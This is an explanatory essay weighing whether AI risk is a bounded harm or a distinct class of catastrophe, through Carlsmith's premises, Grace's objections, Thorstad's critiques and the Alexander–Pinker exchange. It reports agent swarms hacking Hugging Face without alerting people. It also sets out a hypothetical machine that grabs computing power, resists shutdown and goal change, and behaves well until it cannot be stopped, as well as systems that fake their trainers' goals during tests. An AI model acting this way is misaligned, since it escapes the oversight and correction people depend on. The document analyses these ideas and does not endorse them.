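# Is AI risk a bounded concern or a distinct class of catastrophe? The sceptical and concerned positions compared

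## What the two sides disagree about

AI risk, as people now debate it, is the possibility that a very capable AI system ends up with goals nobody wanted and that people cannot stop it. People disagree about how seriously to take that possibility. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to debate it. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and called most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous". Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker responded at much greater length in late November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

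Robbins (2026) points out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Alexander and Pinker both call AI dangerous and want it regulated, and that neither wants a ban. They disagree about whether one kind of harm belongs in the same category as all the others.

### The basic terms

Unfriendly AI is the older name for the thing people fear: a highly capable AI system whose goals conflict with human interests. The name suggests malice, but the people who coined it meant nothing of the sort. The stock illustration, which Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, passes on to general readers, is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine with the single goal of making paperclips, which uses up everything within reach as raw material, people included. It has nothing against anybody. (Pinker's letter puts the same machine at the head of his list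 of preposterous scenarios.)

Researchers now more often talk about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it more broadly to include conflict with human values as well as human intentions. The difference matters when a developer has malicious aims, because a system that faithfully serves those aims is aligned under the narrow definition but misaligned under the broad one. The narrow definition is more useful for analysing this dispute because it separates misalignment from misuse.

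Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Official definitions differ on whether that state has to last. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents this definition alongside the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers any case in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they later regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found further disagreement in the literature. Some writers tie loss of control to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable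 machine". Because of these differences, people who agree on the facts of an incident can disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

People could also lose control without the system resisting them. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it active loss of control when an AI system works to undermine the people overseeing it. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to systems so fast or opaque that nobody is really in control any more.

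Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Singal concedes that the word has no precise definition, and Robbins fairly objects, "Smarter at what?" A system that was far ahead of everybody at mathematics and hacking but mediocre at other tasks could be dangerous without meeting the definition.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, they asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). If people permanently lost all say over what happens to them, that would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone were alive and well fed.

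In the feared scenario, developers build a superintelligence, it is misaligned, people lose control of it, and an existential catastrophe follows. But no step implies the next. A misaligned system may be weak or easy to switch off. People may lose control of a system that has no misaligned goals; Stix and colleagues allow for "pure malfunctions" as a trigger, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) holds that there are many other routes. People may also lose control for a week, suffer terrible harm, and then regain it. Sceptics differ a good deal in which step they doubt.

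### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

In misuse, a person intends harm and the system does what that person wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the example of using AI to make intimate images of someone without their consent. An ordinary accident involves no bad intent, only an error by the system. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* lists misleading medical advice among such failures. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose isn't pursuing a goal, and it does nothing more once the patient closes the window.

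The usual example of loss of control now dates from July 2026, when swarms of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that the agents did this without alerting any human, and Singal adds that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. Nobody had asked for the attack, so it wasn't misuse, and it differs from the case of the wrong dose because the agents were pursuing a goal. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them, so the episode fits the European definition of loss of control fairly well but barely fits the stricter one.

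Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since somebody could deliberately build a system to escape control. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) considers this the strongest argument against the sceptics, because careful engineering does nothing to stop a person who wants the machine to be dangerous. The argument shows that AI can be dangerous without an exotic accident, but it leaves open whether such a person could get hold of a superintelligence and whether police and governments could stop them.

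### Four questions that people answer at once

People who say whether they "believe in AI risk" are usually answering four questions at once: whether the danger is possible, how likely it is, how soon it could come, and what anyone should do about it.

Yampolskiy's survey collects some three dozen objections to worrying about AI and sorts them into six categories, such as priorities, technical matters and ethics. Grouping the objections together hides the fact that they answer different questions. "Superintelligence is Impossible" denies the possibility, while "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic" grants the possibility but disputes the odds. "Too Far" is about timing. "Something Else is More Important" concerns only what to do, and a person could say it while expecting disaster. Yampolskiy writes from the concerned side and compares scepticism about AI risk to the denial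 of climate change. The comparison suits an outright refusal to look at the evidence, but it fits poorly when someone accepts the danger and doubts the timetable. Yampolskiy partly concedes this when he notes that superintelligent systems do not exist, so nobody can test whether they are safe.

Two hypothetical engineers, Marta and Joseph, both accept that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could escape human control and that humanity might not survive. Marta thinks this is unlikely. She expects strong systems to take decades and developers to catch bad goals in weaker systems first, and she would spend money on testing, incident reporting and clearer liability law. Joseph thinks it will probably happen within a few years unless governments agree by treaty to stop training larger models. Asking them whether AI could kill everyone would reveal little about their disagreement, because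 both would say yes.

If Joseph stayed as pessimistic about the outcome but expected it sixty years later, the treaty would start to look premature, though a research programme wouldn't. If Marta kept her long timetable but decided the odds were worse than she had thought, she might want to pay for far more research without feeling any hurry. Marta treats the danger as a live possibility, meaning that it is probable enough to justify some work now, whenever it might come. Joseph makes the imminence claim, that the danger will probably arrive within a few years, so evidence for Marta's position is not necessarily evidence for his.

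Some people distinguish the risk from present AI models from the risk from future ones, though headlines often leave this out. Evan Hubinger leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods work. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could kill all humans, and the press focused on that claim. In the same post, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, similarly concluded that AI systems could not yet bring about loss of control, but that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might, according to Computer Weekly's summary.

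Governments therefore have to choose before they have firm evidence, a problem the 2026 *Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules written early may turn out useless or harmful, but waiting may leave their populations exposed. Even people who are very unsure about likelihood and timing still have to take a position on what to do.

### What "bounded" and "distinct class" mean

Sceptics think societies can limit and repair AI's harms, even severe ones, with the same means they use for other technologies. The concerned side thinks losing control to AI differs in kind from other disasters and requires its own methods.

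One is whether the harm has a ceiling, meaning a worst case that still leaves most of humanity standing. A plane crash has one: it kills the people aboard and perhaps some on the ground. Another is whether people can repair the damage afterwards, as a manufacturer recalls a faulty drug and compensates the patients. Stix and colleagues work with much the same pair of ideas under the names severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on those two axes and drew out three degrees:

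- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and as permanent as an event can be, as with the extinction of humanity.

The scheme is more useful for describing scenarios than for measuring them. It uses economic impact as a stand-in for both axes, on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, and does not estimate how likely any scenario is. But it does clarify that someone who holds the bounded view can accept that people could lose control of an AI system, while expecting that loss of control to stop short of the strict degree.

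Finally, the two sides disagree about whether existing institutions, such as regulators, courts, insurers and safety inspectors, can cope with AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ten difficulties. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give numerical assurances of reliability for AI systems. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law takes years. Developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Courts struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice. When hospitals and banks use products built on the same model, a single fault can spread to all of them.

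Much of that list would look familiar to an official who regulated chemicals or mortgage securities: sellers who know more than buyers, harm that falls on bystanders, and laws that lag behind the market. A defender of the bounded view can accept every item and answer that institutions have fallen behind before and caught up. The gap in basic understanding is harder to dismiss this way, because the people who build a chemical plant can usually explain how it works.

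The distinct-class view rests on the idea that a capable AI system might work against the people trying to correct it, so that repair and regulation would fail together. The size of the possible harm is not enough to put a danger in a class of its own. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, but the methods against it are ordinary astronomy and rocketry, and it does not change course because someone is watching it. Neither view implies a date. Someone can hold the distinct-class view and expect nothing to happen for a century, or hold the bounded view and think that AI is doing serious damage today.

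### How the argument developed

Concern about AI predates the technology. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo every human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to let them keep control of it. The *International AI Safety Report* lists Good and the mathematician Norbert Wiener among those who raised early concerns.

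In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, turned Good's proviso into a research problem. He used "friendly AI" for a system whose goals would stay good for people even as it rewrote itself, and "unfriendly AI" for any system that did not meet that standard. Singal notes that Yudkowsky had previously been one of the optimists. Most professionals were not persuaded. According to a summary quoted by Yampolskiy, a 2009 panel of the main American association of AI researchers was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control.

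The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument at length and brought it to a much larger public. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and two open letters that people often confuse followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* mentions Elon Musk among the thousands who signed. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no probability, date or policy, which is part of why so many people could sign it, as both Marta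 and Joseph could have.

Public interest then faded. By March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* treated the subject as one people had dropped once they began using AI for work and for planning children's parties. Interest returned on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger backed him. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, argued against one. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objected that Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing new and that the press had hardly examined where their claims came from. Both complaints are reasonable, but the lack of novelty doesn't make the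 claims false.

By then the argument no longer had two camps, if it ever had. Texas Public Radio's guide distinguishes the people who want AI to go faster, the populist right, the "safetyists", the effective altruists who fund much of the safety research, the AI ethicists who care most about present harms, and those who regard AI as a normal technology. Some of the alliances are odd. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both called for significant restrictions on AI at the same conference, but disagreed about what those should be. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, that the biggest danger was a few companies controlling AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's current AI chief, warned in late November that people might lose control to a superintelligence,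 and said that avoiding this would probably require the whole industry to change course.

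## The case that AI is a distinct class of catastrophe

People who consider AI a distinct class of catastrophe must explain why an AI system would ever work against the people trying to correct it. The usual explanation involves no malice. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that humanity would die as a side effect of the system using every available resource to reach its goals.

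### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

A final goal is whatever a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't change its goal to winning, even after it learns what people mean by "good".

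The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon disagree because they think a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that this confuses facts with values, since a machine could know that people call the killing wrong and still have no motive to refrain. The reply looks sound, but the thesis it defends covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and goals might still be closely correlated in practice. Developers train systems on human writing and reward the behaviour they like, so the systems' goals aren't random.

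Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) repeats an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which people give a very capable machine the seemingly harmless task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

Suppose the machine ranks its plans only by how likely each one is to end in a proof. Its present computers give it a 30 per cent chance, and ten times as many would give it 50 per cent (the figures are invented), so plans that obtain more computers rank above plans that don't. If the operators intend to switch the machine off on Friday, its chance will fall to zero then, so any plan that keeps it running ranks above any plan that allows the switch-off. The operators might instead give it a new goal, such as forecasting the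 weather. It would then stop working on the proof, so it has reason to protect the goal it has. If the operators knew all this, they would switch it off sooner, which gives the machine reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Häggström notes that Bostrom calls this last step the "treacherous turn". The machine has these reasons even though nobody included computers, survival or secrecy in its goal. Pinker objects that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, but the machine in this example has no such wish.

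However, small changes to the example weaken the conclusion. If the machine had to finish within the hour, collecting computers would waste its time, just as a player in a timed chess game shouldn't use the clock to raise money for better coaching. If resisting the operators would probably fail, and failure meant being scrapped, resistance might be its worst option. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses herself as an example. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would presumably help, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. Whether a goal makes seizing power worthwhile depends on the effort and risk involved, which might be lower for an AI system than for her, though nobody knows by how much.

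Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Extra computers would plausibly be useful to an AI system, but it is much harder to show that real systems will acquire them, and harder still to show that they will acquire enough to disempower humanity.

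Some researchers have tried to close that gap with theorems that treat power roughly as the number of options a situation leaves open. A running machine has many possible futures and a switched-off machine has only one, so a goal picked at random will probably favour a future that requires staying on. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) identifies five problems with the leading theorems. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, written by one of the people who proved such theorems, concedes that part of the work was "a bit tautological", because both sides of an equation depended on the same variable, but maintains that the informal argument is strong. Even without these problems, the theorems would apply mainly to goals picked at random, and developers do not build products that way.

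Häggström admits that the two theses lack the certainty of a theorem, but argues that they have survived more than a decade of scrutiny and that ignoring them would be foolish. This is a fair defence of treating the danger as a real possibility. Anyone who thinks disaster is nearly certain needs the strong version of the theses, and Thorstad's argument against that version is more convincing.

### Carlsmith's six premises

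Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, turned these ideas into an argument that ends with a probability estimate. The estimate covers the period up to 2070, a date he chose so that many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right.

The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand power well enough to predict, roughly as reliably as a person, what would follow if they resisted being switched off. A system could have all three properties without being superintelligent. Each probability below assumes the premises before it are true.

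1. Building such systems will become possible and affordable by 2070: 65 per cent. Carlsmith relies here on his foundation's research into AI forecasts and on his own judgement.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent. Many valuable jobs seem to call for planning and a broad grasp of the world. He leaves 20 per cent for the possibility that collections of specialised tools do the work instead.
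3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent. Developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and they neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives that result. On the other side, training hard against visible power-seeking might remove most of it.
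4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 per cent. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to react, but he doubts that every developer will be careful.
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent. He stresses how far this is from a trillion dollars of damage.
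6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises in order gives 0.52 for the first two (0.65 × 0.80), then 0.208, 0.135, 0.054 and finally 0.051, so his 2021 estimate was about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10 per cent, but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

He acknowledges that the number is very uncertain. When he entered his lowest and highest plausible values, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, partly with his mood. It would be silly to argue over whether the true figure is 5 or 7. The list of premises is more useful, because two people can use it to find where they disagree. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) goes further by restating the premises as claims that evidence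 can support or undermine, such as the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in actual use.

### Does multiplying premises distort the answer?

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in estimates like this the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the total too far. Someone who should assign 95 per cent to each of six premises, but cautiously assigns 80, ends up with 26 per cent instead of 74.

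It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, alignment would evidently have proved difficult and the authorities slow, so a further failure would be more likely than it seems now. The catastrophe could also happen even if a premise were false, for example if a laboratory built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there was little money in it. Carlsmith therefore describes the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

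But the estimate is a lower bound only if the six numbers are right, and they could easily be too high. Carlsmith suspects that detailed pictures of the future like this one generally turn out wrong. He also notes that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues, who are far more worried about it than average. A shorter argument doesn't avoid the problem, because a single premise such as "AI systems will disempower humanity" may contain several unstated steps that all have to go wrong.

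As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. These multiply to 4.6 per cent, close to the original estimate, but the agreement doesn't prove much because he was already used to thinking in six premises. Nobody has measured either bias. Changing the inputs moves the estimate between 1 and 40 per cent, which is a bigger reason for doubt than the method of combining them.

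### How far the worried disagree among themselves

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are much more pessimistic than Carlsmith. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

The pessimists' claim isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 per cent, because it assumes that somebody builds the machine, whereas his figure includes the chance that nobody can or wants to. If we grant his first two premises, the remaining four multiply to about 10 per cent on the 2021 numbers. To approach the pessimists' view, he would have to assign about 95 per cent to each of the four, which gives 81 per cent. Part of the difference is that Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent. Most of it comes from judgements about how hard it is to build a capable system that doesn't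 seek power, and whether people could recover after the first serious failures.

Carlsmith and Muehlhauser both hold the distinct-class view. Carlsmith thinks the danger differs in kind from a reactor accident, but also that the catastrophe probably won't happen by 2070. Muehlhauser expected human-level AI to arrive later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to begin early because he thought the problem would take decades to solve.

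### Grace's objections

Katja Grace, whose surveys of AI researchers supply many of the figures in this debate, has also written one of the fullest lists of gaps in the argument. She divides the case into three claims: superhuman systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad, and the systems will be able to overpower people. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* finds all three likely, but says that coming to doubt any one of them would change the overall conclusion.

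Grace observes that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of systems, from a thermostat to a system that, asked to keep a room at 68 degrees, buys up research laboratories and builds a mining empire to make sure of it. Only systems towards the far end have reason to take control of everything. A program in between could use strategies and forecasts, like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains. If the extreme kind is as hard to handle as the worried side believes, customers should prefer the moderate kind.

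Carlsmith's argument partly avoids this objection because it requires a system only to plan and to understand how power would help its plans, not to maximise anything. But a weaker form of the objection still applies, because the less consistently a system pursues its goal, the less reason there is to expect it to take every opportunity to gain power.

Grace's doubts that AI systems will have bad goals rest on how the systems learn. An older argument held that human values are fragile, so that if one component, such as boredom, were left out, the ideal future might be a single perfect moment repeated for ever. She compares this to a child who draws a face and forgets the nose. Image generators that have learned from many photographs almost never leave out the nose, and a system that learned human values equally well might carry them out better than she does. A commenter on her post objected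 that faces can be observed directly, whereas values have to be inferred from behaviour that includes mistakes. Grace herself raises a more serious exception, which is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its trainers want. Its real goals could then be almost anything. How often this happens has to be determined from experiments and real incidents.

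On the third claim, Grace thinks people credit individual intelligence with what whole societies have done. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest men alive, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years. So a single machine somewhat brighter than a person shouldn't be able to out-invent a civilisation. This argument is good for one machine but weak for a great many, because artificial agents could also form groups and use technology, as Carlsmith points out. Grace expects them to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. The important quantities are then the total amount of thinking they do and how much of it serves goals that nobody intended.

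Grace's most awkward objection is about companies. Corporations pursue goals that differ from those of humanity at large, can do things no individual can, and seek power. Replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument therefore appears to imply that corporations will destroy the world. Carlsmith replies that human organisations depend on human abilities and that human values guide them from within, which would not hold for a company with no people in it. Grace anticipated this reply and accepts that it may work, provided proponents state those restraints openly in the argument. Doing so would improve the argument by directing attention to how many people remain in the loop and how much they can refuse to do.

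In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer Grace point by point. They argue that existing work already addresses her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them, and that current alignment methods are probably not enough. Changing the argument to meet an objection is legitimate, but each version then needs its own estimate. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone gets to "overwhelmingly likely".

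### Recursive self-improvement

Part of the fear is about how fast AI could advance. Häggström thinks that once AI matches human researchers, recursive self-improvement could make development orders of magnitude faster. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme version of this acceleration.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) challenges the growth that an intelligence explosion assumes. Most accounts of an explosion need growth faster than ordinary exponential growth. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence first doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month eighteen, and approaches infinity at month eighteen. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 paper that fitted this type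 of curve to world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026, whereas the actual population is a little over eight billion.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold.

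The best reply also comes from the chip example. Capacity kept doubling through those decades because companies spent enormously more money and labour on the problem. AI systems that could do research would add to the labour, and more chips would mean more of these systems. The outcome then depends on whether the effort grows faster than the difficulty, which we can't settle from first principles. Grace similarly says that finding a feedback loop gives us no information about how fast it runs. Measurements of AI systems doing AI research are better evidence.

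Thorstad's criticism applies most strongly to scenarios in which an AI system goes from capable assistant to vastly superhuman within days. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such rapid growth. Slower growth would give people more time to notice and correct failures, which bears on his later premises, but a system could still seek power after becoming capable gradually.

### What is supposed to set AI apart

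The main reason for treating loss of control as a distinct class of catastrophe is that a capable system with the wrong goals might try to resist removal. Contamination from a reactor meltdown is also hard to remove but, as Carlsmith puts it, it isn't *trying* to stay. People on the concerned side usually add that the first serious failure may be impossible to recover from, that many copies of a system may fail together, and that there is no past record from which to estimate a frequency. The table compares AI with three other dangers on these features.

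| Feature | Loss of control to AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source of harm plans against correction | Yes, if the system is capable and misaligned | Weapons don't, but enemy commanders do | A germ evolves without planning; an attacker can plan | No, though some people resist the remedies |
| Failure may allow no second try | Yes, if systems hide their aims until they can win | Possibly, after an all-out exchange | Possibly, with a very lethal and contagious germ | Mostly gradual, with some permanent losses |
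| Copies fail together | Yes, if they share a flaw | Partly, since one launch can set off others | Yes, since each copy of the germ does the same harm | No, the sources are many and varied |
| No past frequency | None for the catastrophe itself | Two bombs used in 1945, no exchange between nuclear powers | Natural pandemics are a partial guide | Long climate records, but none of a global collapse |

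Three of the four features are fairly common among other threats. Nobody has a frequency for all-out nuclear war either. Pathogens copy themselves, and Carlsmith concedes that they and computer viruses are a closer analogy for AI than radiation is. Human enemies also plan.

Human enemies, though, have bodies and known locations. Deterrence works because each side knows where to strike back, and Carlsmith notes that an AI system might have no such "return address". It might also keep back-up copies of itself, and germs wouldn't harm it. People would have their own advantages, including infrastructure suited to humans.

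Planning also changes the other rows of the table. A flaw that copies share is worse if the copies can coordinate. Tests are less informative if a system waiting for its opportunity would pass them as a safe one would. Without planning, AI looks like a bad pandemic or a bad software fault. Similarly, Carlsmith finds it hard to see why, if a system doesn't try to keep its power, people would fail to notice and contain the damage before it reached an existential scale.

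Humanity would probably get several tries at the smaller versions of the problem, which weakens the idea that there is no second try. Carlsmith can imagine people containing a long run of increasingly severe failures, such as stolen money and seized infrastructure, each followed by recalls, new laws or treaties. Incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face could serve as warnings of this sort. Countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have largely left human cloning alone, and Muehlhauser mentions the agreement that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Such corrections could fail if AI improved too quickly, if careful developers lost out to careless ones, or if the dangerous systems were good at avoiding detection.

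### One catastrophe or many small ones

The argument so far is based on the assumption that the disaster has a single cause, a takeover by one or more misaligned systems. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis. In the accumulative case, many lesser harms from AI weaken institutions until a shock that a more resilient world would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

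To show how that might happen, she describes a scenario set in 2040 that doesn't require a superintelligence. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made public argument nearly impossible. Insecure household devices give criminals a way into national networks, surveillance has spread through both democracies and dictatorships, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people don't believe their governments, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

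Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. Covid-19 showed that a shock can spread everywhere, but most economies and supply chains then recovered, and her hypothesis is about an irreversible collapse. She explains how things could get very bad much more clearly than why they would stay that way permanently.

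If Kasirzadeh is right, the line between existential risk and the everyday harms of AI is less sharp than both camps suppose, because harms such as deepfakes and insecure refrigerators can contribute to extinction. But her scenario lacks the feature that most set AI apart from other risks, an opponent that plans against correction. She likens it to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major harm. Someone who holds the bounded view could accept most of her scenario and conclude that existing regulators need to do their jobs better and coordinate with one another.

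Kasirzadeh draws a similar conclusion for this half of the problem. She would put decisive risks under central control, modelled on the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she would also set up a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for trouble building up across banks.

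## The case that the risk is worth funding whether or not it is near

Carlsmith thought in 2021 that a catastrophe by 2070 was unlikely, but he still considered it serious enough to write a long report about. Many people similarly regard loss of control as a real possibility and want work on it funded, but don't claim that it is near. How much funding they can reasonably ask for depends on which of several different claims they are making.

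### From spare time to emergency measures

"AI risk is worth worrying about" can mean that a graduate student should read up on it at weekends, or that governments should shut down data centres. The table lists five versions of the claim, from least to most drastic.

| The risk is worth... | What has to be true | How much timing matters |
|---|---|---|
| someone's spare time | The danger is possible and the argument for it has no obvious flaw | Hardly at all |
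| a salary | There is a question on which a paid person could make progress | A little |
| a research field | The probability isn't negligible, there are many such questions, and too few people work on them | Somewhat, because the work has to suit the systems that eventually arrive |
| a top public priority | The danger compares with pandemics or nuclear war, and public money would reduce it | A good deal, because other dangers compete for this year's budget |
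| emergency measures | Disaster is likely soon, gentler measures would come too late, and the drastic ones would work | Almost entirely |

Each step down the table requires more evidence and a different kind of evidence. A high probability of disaster doesn't justify paying someone to work on the problem if nobody can say what work they would do. Making the risk a public priority requires comparing it with other dangers, and the one-sentence statement of May 2023 made that comparison without giving any figures. Emergency measures impose heavy burdens on people who never agreed to them, so the case for them must include some reason to think they would work.

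Marta expects strong systems to take decades and wants a research field, while Joseph wants emergency measures, including a treaty to stop training.

### Where sceptics and believers agreed

Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, lists eminent researchers who took the danger seriously. They include Stuart Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). Newspapers at the time often contrasted worried celebrities such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking with the supposedly calm people who built AI.

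Alexander then compared what the two sides recommended and found hardly any difference. Sceptics kept saying that nobody was anywhere near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both points and reported that the leaders of the worried side did too. Both sides wanted a few bright people to start on the preliminary problems, without anyone panicking.

Yann LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people should still think about it and design precautions. He compared this to the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which met before genetic engineering was widely used. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom headlines presented as reassuring, thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance justified some time and effort. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna,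 2015), Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute summarised the consensus as the view that hype is bad and research is good.

This was agreement only about paying a few salaries, though, not about anything more expensive. Alexander also chose the researchers himself and listed only those with strong statements on record, so we can't tell from his post how common the agreement was. He acknowledged serious differences over how quickly to act, and traced most of them to the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so fast that events are out of control before anyone can respond. Someone who rules that out can be more comfortable waiting to deal with the problem when it comes. The agreement about bans no longer holds, because some of the most worried people now want to stop the development of more powerful systems.

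### Mistaking concern for a forecast

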